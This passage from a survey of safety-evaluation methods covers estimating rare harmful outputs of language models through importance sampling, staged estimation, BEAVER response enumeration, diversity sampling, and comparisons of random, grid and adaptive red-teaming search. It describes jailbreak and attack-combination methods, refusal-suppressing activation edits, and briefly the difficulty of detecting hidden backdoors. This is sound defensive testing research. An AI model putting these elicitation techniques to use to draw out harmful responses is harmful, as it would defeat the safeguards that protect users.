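Lower scores are better, and the measure penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods at every model size. The random walk did best on the two larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

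Extrapolation could still be useful where searching is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

With importance sampling, the estimate also leaves out any kind of failing prompt that the search never produces, and the tester gets no warning. An attacker that relies on a few strategies is therefore a poor basis for the estimate. The tester must also know how likely users are to send each prompt, which is easy to calculate for tokens drawn independently from a list but not for real messages.

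### Reaching rare events in stages

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued this work on small models. They point out that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all their estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

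Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event by working through a series of more common ones. The tester might keep the tenth of the samples that come closest to the event, generate new samples similar to those, and repeat. If this takes six stages, the event has a probability of about 0.1^6, or one in a million. Parulekar and Liu apply the method to the model's internal activity rather than to its inputs. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, it did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

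*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a staged method for studying whole responses without access to the model's internal values. The method turns random numbers into strings of tokens, keeps the prompts that come closest to the unwanted behaviour and generates similar ones. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long responses, and most of them for endless repetition too. As few as 200 prompts were enough for an estimate, but the estimates changed substantially when the tokens came from a different model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't predict how often users will see the behaviour.

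*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling on benchmarks that models have nearly solved. Because failures follow patterns, the method can learn which inputs are likely to cause them and test those more often. For error rates between 0.1 and 0.01 percent, its estimates have a standard error of about 1 percent of the error rate. Ordinary random sampling would need about 10 million to 100 million inputs for the same precision.

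### Where sampling has the advantage

Enumeration can show that a listed region contains no failures, but not how often users will encounter failures elsewhere. Random samples of users' messages can measure that rate, within the limits of the sample size. If n random tests find no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. This bound depends only on the number of tests, so it is just as tight for conversations thousands of tokens long as for two-token prompts.

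Sampling can also reveal a factor that nobody thought to list. Before GPT-5.1, OpenAI had no category for misuse of the browser tool as a calculator. Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of responses to randomly chosen conversations would have revealed the behaviour before release. Testing every cell of a factor model would have caught it only if the judge already checked for it or could flag unexpected behaviour. This is only one example, though, and the behaviour was relatively common.

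Sampling is much worse at finding isolated failures. Williams and colleagues note that a sample of a million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance is about 10 percent. If a prompt accounts for one message in a trillion, a service that receives 2.5 billion messages a day would receive it about once every 400 days.

Forecasting, importance sampling and working in stages can all help measure failures too rare for ordinary sampling, but they depend on some sign that failure is near. There is no such sign if the prompts similar to a failing one are perfectly safe and have no raised elicitation probability, as with a well-hidden backdoor. A tester could still find the failing prompt by enumeration, but only if it belongs to a region small enough to list.

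## Can the responses to a single prompt be enumerated?

A tester who sends every prompt in a region once can still miss those on which a model fails only occasionally, and such prompts seem to be common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, one response was generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, and then 10,000 responses were sampled.

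| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one for about 63 percent of requests.

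Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, and most of the responses are similar refusals. But a tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any response and add up the probabilities of the unsafe ones. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines harmful reachability as this sum over responses up to a fixed length, and points out that two models may refuse the same prompt and still have very different sums.

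There are far too many possible responses to list them all, just as there are too many prompts. But responses, unlike prompts, have a natural order, given by the probability the model assigns to each. A small number of the most likely responses may account for most of the total probability.

### A tree of partial responses

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this order to search a tree in which each branch is the beginning of a response. Their program repeats the following steps:

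1. Pick the unresolved branch with the highest probability.
2. If the response is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of each next token, and add a branch for each.
3. If the response is complete, have the oracle check it, and add its probability to the safe total or the unsafe total.
4. Stop when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, ε.

At any point in the enumeration, the elicitation probability is at least the unsafe total and at most 1 minus the safe total. The gap between these bounds is the total probability of the unresolved branches, whose completions might be safe or unsafe.

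Here is an invented model with only three tokens, "No", "Sure" and a marker that ends the response. The prompt is a request the model should refuse, and any response containing "Sure" counts as unsafe.

| Response so far | Next is "No" | Next is "Sure" | Response ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sure | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

With a tolerance of 0.08, the search takes six steps:

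| Step | Branch | Probability | Result | Bounds on the elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 1.00 | Expand | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | No … | 0.70 | Expand | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | No (complete) | 0.56 | Safe | 0 to 0.44 |
| 4 | Sure … | 0.20 | Expand | 0 to 0.44 |
| 5 | Sure (complete) | 0.12 | Unsafe | 0.12 to 0.44 |
| 6 | Empty response | 0.10 | Safe | 0.12 to 0.34 |

Four branches remain, with probabilities of 0.07, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03. They add up to 0.22, the gap between the final bounds. So after three runs of the model, the tester knows that it gives an unsafe response between 12 and 34 percent of the time.

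The search could have been shorter, because nothing that follows "Sure" can make the response safe again. If the oracle checks partial responses too, it can mark that whole branch as unsafe at once. Two runs of the model are then enough to put the elicitation probability between 27 and 34 percent. BEAVER uses this shortcut when later tokens can't undo a violation.

### Why the search ends

Partial responses of the same length are alternatives to one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Fewer than 1/ε of them can therefore have a probability above ε. For instance, there can't be five partial responses of the same length that each have a probability above 0.2. If a response has at most L tokens, the model only ever has to continue partial responses of 0 to L − 1 tokens, which makes L different lengths. The total number of expansions is therefore less than

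L × 1/ε = L/ε

For 32-token responses and a tolerance of 0.001, the limit is 32,000 runs of the model, regardless of vocabulary size. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that expands one branch per run can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs, since it would have to expand the same branches.

But the tolerance applies to each branch separately, and thousands of tiny branches can add up to a lot. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if more than 10 percent of its responses violate the property and safe otherwise. If the bounds fall on both sides of 10 percent, the prompt stays undecided. They tested one model, Qwen3 4B, on 300 coding prompts at three tolerances:

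| Tolerance | Average runs per prompt | Average gap between bounds | Undecided prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39 points | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25 points | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15 points | 99 |

Each tightening took five or six times as many runs, and even the last left an average gap of 15 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out a failure that happens once in 10,000 responses. The search also starts with the most probable responses, so it usually reaches rare ones last. So BEAVER is much better suited to showing that a prompt fails often than to showing that it almost never fails.

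### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using three tasks with 300 prompts each. Every prompt included a system prompt written to encourage violations. In the privacy task, a violation was revealing an email address from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the failed company's emails. In the coding task, it was writing C or C++ code that matched any of a list of insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, it was producing text that a classifier scored as toxic.

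They compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples whole responses, adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones and derives bounds in the same way. The counts below are out of a total of 1,500 across all five models.

| Task | Longest response | Risky prompts found by BEAVER | Risky prompts found by sampling | Runs used by sampling, relative to BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 769 | 13 times |
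| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 485 | 1.5 times |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | About 130 | 4.4 times |

BEAVER's largest advantage, a factor of 7.6, was on toxicity. A sentence can continue offensively in countless ways, each with a tiny probability, so adding up individual samples makes little progress. BEAVER can count a whole branch as soon as it turns toxic. In the privacy task, a few addresses had most of the probability, and both methods found them.

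Ordinary sampling could also have found these failures, despite the factor of 7.6. The sampling verifier ignores how often each response comes up, which a normal confidence interval takes into account. Its budget of 2,500 runs is enough for about 78 responses of 32 tokens. If 20 of those were toxic, a 95 percent confidence interval would put the rate well above 10 percent. BEAVER's advantages here are that an unlucky sample can't make its bounds wrong, and that it doesn't rerun the model on the same opening words.

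### Sampling prompts and enumerating responses

BEAVER handles one prompt at a time, so Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random from a larger set and enumerate each one's responses as far as the tolerance allows. Property-based testing, by contrast, applies both enumeration and random sampling to the inputs.

The privacy set, for example, has 10,000 prompts. BEAVER found that 145 of the 300 sampled prompts were risky for Gemma 3 12B, the lowest count of the five models. It follows, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 42 percent of the prompts in the set are risky for each model. The corresponding minimum was 27 percent for insecure code. For toxicity, it ranged from 14 percent for Qwen3 4B to 90 percent for Gemma. The confidence level accounts only for the random sampling of prompts. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the true shares may be higher.

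The same combination could give stronger reassurance than testing a single response to each prompt. If BEAVER certified all 300 sampled prompts as safe, then by the rule of three, at most about 1 percent of the full set would be risky. If the tester saw only one clean response to each of the 300, the limit would be about 10 percent, because a risky prompt may fail only slightly more than one time in ten and would usually pass a single test.

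The prompts could also come from a list. BEAVER averaged less than five seconds per prompt on the coding and toxicity tasks when running 32 prompts at once. At that speed, it could check ASTRAL's 1,260 prompts in under two hours, but only for responses of 32 tokens.

Wadhwa and colleagues also applied the mixture to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They sampled the chains and enumerated the answers that could follow each one. Among chains whose draft code passed the security check, 22 percent led to a risky answer in one model and 49 percent in another. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

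### Access, oracles and long responses

BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so it works for developers and for anyone with an open-weight model, but not for outsiders who can only send prompts to a commercial service. Its bounds apply only at temperature 1.

BEAVER also computes its bounds as if the oracle were correct. If the toxicity classifier misses an insult, BEAVER counts that response as safe, and the proof is still valid for the property as the classifier defines it. The oracle must be deterministic, which rules out a judge model that may give different verdicts on the same response.

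Response length is probably the biggest obstacle. Suppose a model always chooses between two equally likely next tokens. After ten tokens, each of the 1,024 possible openings has a probability just below 0.001. At a tolerance of 0.001, the search would stop there after 1,023 runs. If no response had ended and the oracle could not judge an opening, the bounds would still be 0 and 1.

Similarly, when a reasoning model's chain ended in a decision to refuse, the answer could usually be worded in many ways, each with a small probability. BEAVER could certify the answer as safe after only 45 of 103 such chains in one model and 1 of 301 in the other. BEAVER also misses failures that occur after its 32-token limit, because it treats a response that reaches the limit as complete. A response that starts harmlessly and turns unsafe at the fortieth token would count as safe.

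### Searching for unsafe responses first

A tester looking for rare failures may prefer to follow the branches that look most dangerous, even if they aren't the most probable. Nazeri and colleagues do this by comparing the model's internal activity on each partial response with its activity on known harmful text. They add up the probabilities of the harmful branches they find. This sum can't exceed the elicitation probability, so it is a lower bound even if the comparison guides the search badly.

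In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, which showed only that the rate was below about 5 percent. The guided search proved that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million. That rules out a rate of zero, but the range between the two figures is very wide. The guided search gives no upper bound, so it cannot certify a prompt as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of it and gave it BEAVER's budget on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, their version certified 6 prompts as risky for one model and 20 for another, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. But that comparison used the 10 percent threshold, which favours a search that starts with probable responses.

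In *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) ask the narrower question of whether any single harmful response has a probability above some threshold. They lower the threshold for longer responses because any one long response is improbable. If the search finds a harmful response above the threshold, it returns that response as an example, but a "no" is conclusive only if the search has covered every response above the threshold, which it often can't do. In the later *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, the same researchers allowed ten minutes per prompt, and 41 to 70 percent of the searches ran out of time, depending on the model.

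Even if enumeration shows that no single harmful response has a probability above the threshold, it doesn't determine the elicitation probability. If a model has a thousand harmful wordings, each with a probability of one in a million, it gives a harmful response once in a thousand tries on average, but enumeration with a threshold of one in 100,000 would find none of them.

### Making harmful responses more common

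When responses are too long to enumerate, a tester can return to sampling and make it more efficient. The tail-risk researchers use importance sampling, this time on a single prompt's responses. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

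Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so half the time. Then 500 responses from the altered model will include about 250 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would have only a 5 percent chance of including any. In the experiments, the method roughly matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it can miss kinds of harmful response that the altered model rarely gives.

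These estimates can depend heavily on wording. For one request, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, none of which was meant as an attack. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to a nearly identical one, so forecasts of deployment risk need many prompts.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of the altered one, and regularly shift the budget towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Such responses are hard to recognise. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that the ideal score for a partial response would be its chance of ending in the event. Before the first token, that chance is the probability the tester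 is trying to estimate.

### Sampling for variety

Hajra and colleagues have a different aim, which is to find as many kinds of unsafe response as possible within a small budget. Unsafe responses usually differ in meaning from refusals, so a varied set of responses is more likely to include one. Their method begins many responses and finishes only a few:

| Stage | Responses in progress | Tokens added to each |
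|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 |

After each of the first three stages, the program keeps a subset that balances variety of meaning against how probable the text is. It chooses this subset without a judge, so it can keep kinds of failure that a judge would overlook. The four stages generate about 94,000 tokens, compared with 524,000 for finishing all 1,024 responses.

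Hajra and colleagues tested four open models on four sets of harmful requests. This table shows the average share of requests for which at least one response was unsafe:

| Responses finished | Ordinary sampling | Sampling for variety |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 96% | Not tested |

Finishing 64 varied responses revealed unsafe responses to about as many requests as finishing 1,024 ordinary ones, in 8 to 29 percent of the time. Training a model to avoid the unsafe responses found this way reduced its failures from 75 percent of requests to 24 percent, compared with 36 percent when the unsafe responses came from ordinary sampling.

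The method can't measure an elicitation probability, though, because the program selects which responses to finish, so they no longer appear as often as the model would produce them. For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply if the method finds no unsafe responses. It could also miss unsafe responses that resemble refusals, such as one that opens with an apology and then helps.

Searching the responses to a single prompt also does not replace varying the prompt. On Qwen3 32B, 1,024 ordinary responses exposed only 56 percent of the requests in one benchmark, and 64 varied ones exposed 43 percent. When Hajra and colleagues added a short phrase to every prompt, 64 varied responses exposed all the requests and 64 ordinary ones exposed 99 percent. The single most probable response to each altered prompt exposed 64 percent.

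## Does structured testing find more failures than random testing at equal cost?

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison, for unsafe behaviour, of purely random red-teaming and testing that combines enumeration with random sampling. The closest experiments compare individual methods, such as a complete grid and random combinations of attributes. Others test adaptive search, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. Adaptive search usually finds the most failures, while grids and covering arrays find only modestly more than random choice, or no more.

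### Two hours per method

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on six language models, giving each method two hours per model to draw out unsafe responses.

| Method | How it chooses tests |
|---|---|
| Random search | Picks a value for each of eight factors at random |
| Combinatorial testing | Covers combinations of values of any four factors |
| ASTRAL | Covers every cell of its own, smaller factor model |
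| Evolutionary search | Starts with 20 random tests, keeps those with the least safe responses, then swaps and alters their values |

The eight factors included the safety category, politeness, slang and small errors such as missing words. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and near-duplicate prompts didn't count.

ASTRAL's complete grid found more failures than random search and combinatorial testing on only two of the six models. On the other four, the three methods did about equally well. Evolutionary search found the most failures on every model, and its tests failed on average 2.2 times as often as those of the best alternative.

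The ranking changes if the goal is variety. Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all four methods, grouped similar prompts into clusters and calculated the share of clusters that each method had reached:

| Model | Random | Combinatorial | ASTRAL | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 89% | 89% | 56% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 90% | 58% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 88% | 65% | 79% |
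| Qwen 3 8B | 91% | 91% | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 96% | 96% | 93% | 98% |

Random search reached more clusters of similar prompts than evolutionary search on four models, even though it found fewer failures. Evolutionary search reached more clusters only on GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to break. However, a cluster isn't necessarily a failure mode, and the clusters exclude any failures that all four methods missed.

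ASTRAL's low scores may reflect its factor model more than enumeration itself. It had fewer factors to vary, so it could not generate some kinds of prompt however thoroughly it covered its cells. Failures were also very common in this experiment. Even on GPT-5-Chat, 27 percent of the evolutionary tests failed, and on Mistral 7B 80 percent did. When failures are this common, random testing soon finds many of them, and a covering array adds little.

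### A complete grid of 400 changes

Measuring the share of failures that a short test set misses requires running the full set. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. It altered each image in five ways, such as blurring it or changing the contrast, and each question in five ways, such as adding typos or changing capitalization. Each alteration had four strengths, which gave 20 altered images and 20 altered questions, or 400 combinations, for each original image-question pair.

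They also tested each original pair and its 40 single changes, which brought the total to 441 inputs per question. With 1,500 questions and four open models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, this produced about 2.6 million responses. Each cell of the grid is one fixed input, and the models always chose the most probable next token. One response is therefore much stronger evidence about a cell here than in ASTRAL, where a cell contains countless prompts.

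Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. It failed 155 of these (29 percent) under at least one combination of changes, although it got only 0.5 percent of the combined tests wrong. In one case, the model correctly answered "black" when the image was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained characters that scanning software might misread, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made together.

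Suppose that h of a question's n cells fail and a tester picks B different cells at random. The chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − C(n − h, B) / C(n, B)

where C(n, B) is the number of ways to choose B cells from n. With 4 failing cells in 400 and 25 tests, most of the terms cancel:

1 − (375 × 374 × 373 × 372) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.23

The first failing cell has 375 chances in 400 of being among the untested cells. If it is, the second has 374 in 399, and so on. Here is the chance for other numbers of failing cells:

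| Failing cells out of 400 | Chance that 25 random tests find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 8 | 41% |
| 40 | 93% |

Wan and Wang compared random choice with three other ways to pick 25 tests. They counted the affected questions that each would have found:

| How to choose the 25 tests | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
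| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 arrays | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The figures for random testing are averages across questions, some with few failing cells and others with many. The comparison also skips repeated inputs, which occur because some edits leave a short question unchanged.

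The learned order ranks the cells by how often the other models failed on them, measured on images that were not in the test. Its advantage was largest when the fewest tests were allowed. With ten tests per question, it found about 70 percent of the affected Qwen questions, while testing the strongest changes first found about 30 percent.

### Why covering every pair fell short

The four factors in the covering arrays were the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change. An array needs at least 25 tests because there are 25 ways to pair a kind of image change with a kind of text change. An array of that minimum size tests each pairing once, at one of its 16 combinations of strengths.

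The "brown" answer came from the mildest blur combined with the second-mildest character confusion, so it depended on all four factors. An array that covers every pair of values has only about a 1 in 16 chance of including any particular combination of all four factors, the same chance as 25 random tests.

The arrays still did somewhat better than random tests, possibly because failing cells cluster. If eight of the 16 cells for blur and typing errors fail, an array has about a 50 percent chance of hitting a failing cell, compared with 41 percent for random tests.

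Testing the strongest changes first also starts with one test for each pairing, but at full strength, where failures were more common. An array has to include mild strengths too. On Qwen2.5-VL, testing the strongest changes first found 65 percent of the affected questions, while the 64 arrays each found between 41 and 61 percent.

Full-strength tests miss some failures, however. Of the Qwen2.5-VL questions that also passed all 25 full-strength tests, 14 percent failed elsewhere in the grid. A stronger text edit can change different letters from a weaker one, so a model can pass the stronger test and still fail the weaker one.

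To learn the order, someone must first enumerate the grid on earlier models. Wan and Wang estimate that this takes 327,000 to 420,000 calls for three other models. Using the results to test a new model on 300 questions takes only 10,000 to 13,000. The order is therefore worth learning for a developer who tests one version after another, but not for someone who tests a single model once.

The failures seem mostly genuine. When Wan and Wang reran the failing Qwen tests, about 90 percent failed again, while fewer than 1 percent of matched passing tests changed result. A manual review upheld 57 of 71 failures. But all of this evidence concerns wrong answers to harmless questions, or answers that ignored an instruction to be brief. Misreading a blurred picture may have little in common with granting a harmful request.

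*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested refusals on a much smaller complete grid, in which each harmful request appeared in five wordings with the same meaning. Testing one randomly chosen wording per request would find, on average, 53 percent of the requests for which at least one wording got an unsafe response.

| Wordings tested at random | Share of affected requests found |
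|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 100% |

The first row implies that an affected request failed in two or three of its five wordings on average. Random sampling works well when failures are that dense, and testing every wording mainly helps with the few requests that fail in only one. Failures were much sparser for Qwen2.5-VL, where an affected question failed in only about seven of its 400 cells.

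### Learning which combinations work

Requests and attack tactics can be combined in far more ways than anyone can test. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) started from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that an earlier project had collected. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 670 million combinations, and a run of 10,000 tests covers about 0.0015 percent of them.

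The earlier project, WildTeaming, had combined them at random. Zymet and colleagues instead trained a small neural network during the run:

1. Draw 500 combinations at random.
2. Have the network predict how likely each one is to succeed, with some random variation so that uncertain combinations also get a chance.
3. Give the best-scoring combination to an attacker model, which writes a prompt from it.
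4. Have a judge model assess the response, and update the network with the verdict.

Both methods used the same attacker model and judge, and each ran for 10,000 tests. The running times were also about the same, so this is one of the fairest comparisons available. Zymet and colleagues tried an exploratory version of the network and an aggressive one that favoured whatever had already worked. These are the results on Llama 3 70B, the hardest of their three targets:

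| | Random combination | Exploratory | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity between attacks | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The aggressive version succeeded about five times as often as random combination but exposed only 22 percent more requests, averaging more than four successes per exposed request. The exploratory version's attack success rate was about a third of the aggressive version's, but it exposed more requests, with hardly any increase in similarity. A tester who wants to know which requests get through would prefer the exploratory version.

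As with the image questions, training on one model helped in testing another. A network trained on Mistral 7B and used on Llama 3 70B without further training succeeded 18 or 25 percent of the time, depending on the version, compared with 9 percent for random combination. The training took another 10,000 tests, which the second figure doesn't include.

Wei and colleagues report a larger advantage for learned search, but against a weaker baseline. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for six kinds of misbehaviour, including data leaks and misuse of tools. They gave every method the same number of queries.

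| Method | Validated failures |
|---|---|
| Random generation | 5 |
| Three human experts | 12 |
| Published attack templates | 18 |
| AdvPrompter, an automated attacker | 23 |
| Learned search | 47 |

The random generator assembled prompts from sentence patterns and short word sequences, and Wei and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. The gap of 47 to 5 therefore doesn't measure how learned search would compare with random draws from a good factor model. Zymet and colleagues' random baseline, which combined real requests with real tactics, was much harder to beat.

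Another of their experiments is more relevant to enumeration. The full search had to cover a short list of six categories, and it found 47 failures across all six. Without that requirement, it found 44, all in two categories. The requirement therefore increased the variety of failures without reducing their number.

### Lists written by a model

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closer to the combined design in *Who Tests the Testers?*. They tested agents that can send emails or transfer money. Such agents may cause harm through their actions rather than their text, for example by sending money to an outdated account number.

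A language model listed 25 patterns of tool use that could go wrong, then wrote 20 cases for each. Chen and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, in which they asked a model directly for unsafe patterns and turned those into the same total of 500 cases. To see which cases were new, they added safety rules from existing benchmarks to the agent's instructions and counted the cases that still ended unsafely.

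They report that their method uncovered more than 20 percent residual unsafe behaviour, and that direct generation was less effective. This supports dividing the space before sampling it. However, a model produced the list of patterns, and the list may be incomplete. The structured method also varied workflow length and user role, so listing the patterns may not account for the whole gain.

A tester who already has a large pool of prompts can choose among them by how the model represents them internally. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmful prompts through a model and extracted the main directions along which its internal activity varied. They then favoured batches of new prompts that covered these directions in ways earlier batches had not.

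In one test, half of the pool consisted of harmless prompts or rewordings of others. After half of the batches from one benchmark, the best version of the method scored 75 percent for valid prompts, while the only baseline, selection by the activity of individual neurons, scored 25 percent. Random selection would score about 50 percent on average, so the baseline did worse than chance, and the method beat random selection by about 25 points, half its lead over the baseline.

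In a second test, 70 percent of the attacks in the pool had failed, and each method was scored on how early it reached the successful ones. A random order would score about 0.5. *RACC* scored 0.66 to 0.70, depending on the version, and the neuron baseline scored 0.56. *RACC* seems to help, at least on the three small open models in this comparison. But it selects from attacks that somebody else has written, and it needs access to the model's internal activity.

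### When the judge picks the winner

Most of these comparisons rely on automated judges. In Moshood and colleagues' test, people confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures flagged by a majority vote of three judge models. The reworded requests came from seven kinds of alteration, five of which produced confirmed failures:

| Alteration | Responses tested | Flagged by judges | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
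| Naming a different social group | 591 | 100 (16.9%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| Paraphrasing | 1,143 | 95 (8.3%) | 8 (0.7%) |
| Replacing words with similar ones | 965 | 50 (5.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Inserting an adjective or adverb | 446 | 32 (7.2%) | 3 (0.7%) |
| Deleting an adjective or adverb | 226 | 33 (14.6%) | 1 (0.4%) |

Naming a different group worked twice as often as paraphrasing according to the judges, but slightly less often according to people. With only 19 confirmed failures, the second ranking could easily be due to chance, and Moshood and colleagues decline to rank the alterations.

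Searching for failures also tends to collect faulty tests, in which the request is no longer harmful. In a sample of 150 variants, 89 percent kept the original harmful intent, but only 28 percent of the 312 flagged cases clearly kept it. We'd expect this, since models are less likely to refuse harmless requests. Repeating the tests didn't remove the problem, and about 80 percent of the repeated responses again counted as compliance, because repetition doesn't make a harmless variant harmful.

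Such errors can reverse a comparison, as an invented example shows. Methods A and B each run 10,000 tests, and the judge catches 80 percent of real failures. It wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless responses to method A's prompts and 2 percent of those to method B's prompts, which are stranger.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 20 | 10 |
| Real failures that the judge catches | 16 | 8 |
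| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 100 | 200 |
| Reported failures | 116 | 208 |

Method B finds half as many real failures as Method A but reports nearly twice as many failures. If the judge had a 1 percent error rate for both methods, Method A would report 116 failures and Method B would report 108. Method A would correctly rank first, but it would appear to find only about 7 percent more failures than Method B, when it really finds twice as many.

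Adaptive search is especially vulnerable to the judge's errors, because it learns from the judge's verdicts and can drift towards prompts whose responses the judge misclassifies. In Sorokin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini both guided the evolutionary search and counted the failures afterwards. On 1,000 labelled responses, it had scored 0.79 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Zymet and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with a different judge. Their trained network succeeded on 93 percent of 400 harmful requests to Llama 3 70B, with up to 150 attempts at each. The network is therefore unlikely to have merely learned the first judge's mistakes, but this evaluation had no random baseline.

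Replacing the judge in an adaptive search also changes the prompts, because the judge's feedback shapes later ones. *CART* (2026) ran every pairing of seven attackers and seven judges against one target model, and the prompts differed across the 49 runs. To compare the judges themselves, the researchers had to give them all the same stored prompts and responses.

### What the differences can and can't be put down to

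These results are fairly discouraging for enumeration if the aim is to find as many failures as possible. ASTRAL's grid did no better than random search on most models, and pairwise arrays beat it by 5 to 15 percentage points on the image questions. Enumeration has a stronger case when a search must cover a short list or when a complete grid guides later tests. Failure counts also omit the guarantee that a complete list can give about the region it covers, and none of these comparisons measures the value of that guarantee.

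Adaptive search has the best record for finding many failures quickly, but its lead over random sampling shrinks when testers count distinct requests or clusters instead of successes. The lead also depends on which method it is compared with. Hajra and colleagues' method of sampling for varied responses found more unsafe responses per exposed request than ordinary sampling in nearly every combination of model and dataset, but its results on the Qwen models were mixed when compared with another method designed to produce varied responses.

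"Equal cost" can mean equal time, equal numbers of tests or equal numbers of distinct inputs, and the studies differ in which they use. A two-hour limit favours methods that choose tests quickly, while a limit on the number of tests leaves out the time spent choosing them. Neither limit includes the work of collecting the lists, training a network on another model or checking the failures by hand.

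None of the experiments on unsafe responses involved very rare failures, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Random combination succeeded against Llama 3 70B about once in 11 tests, so the network had a success to learn from almost immediately. If the rate were one in a million, 10,000 random tests would have about a 1 percent chance of producing at least one success. Until the first success, a network trained only on success or failure could not learn which combinations work better. Evolutionary search could do better if some responses were partly unsafe, because its judge gives a continuous score.
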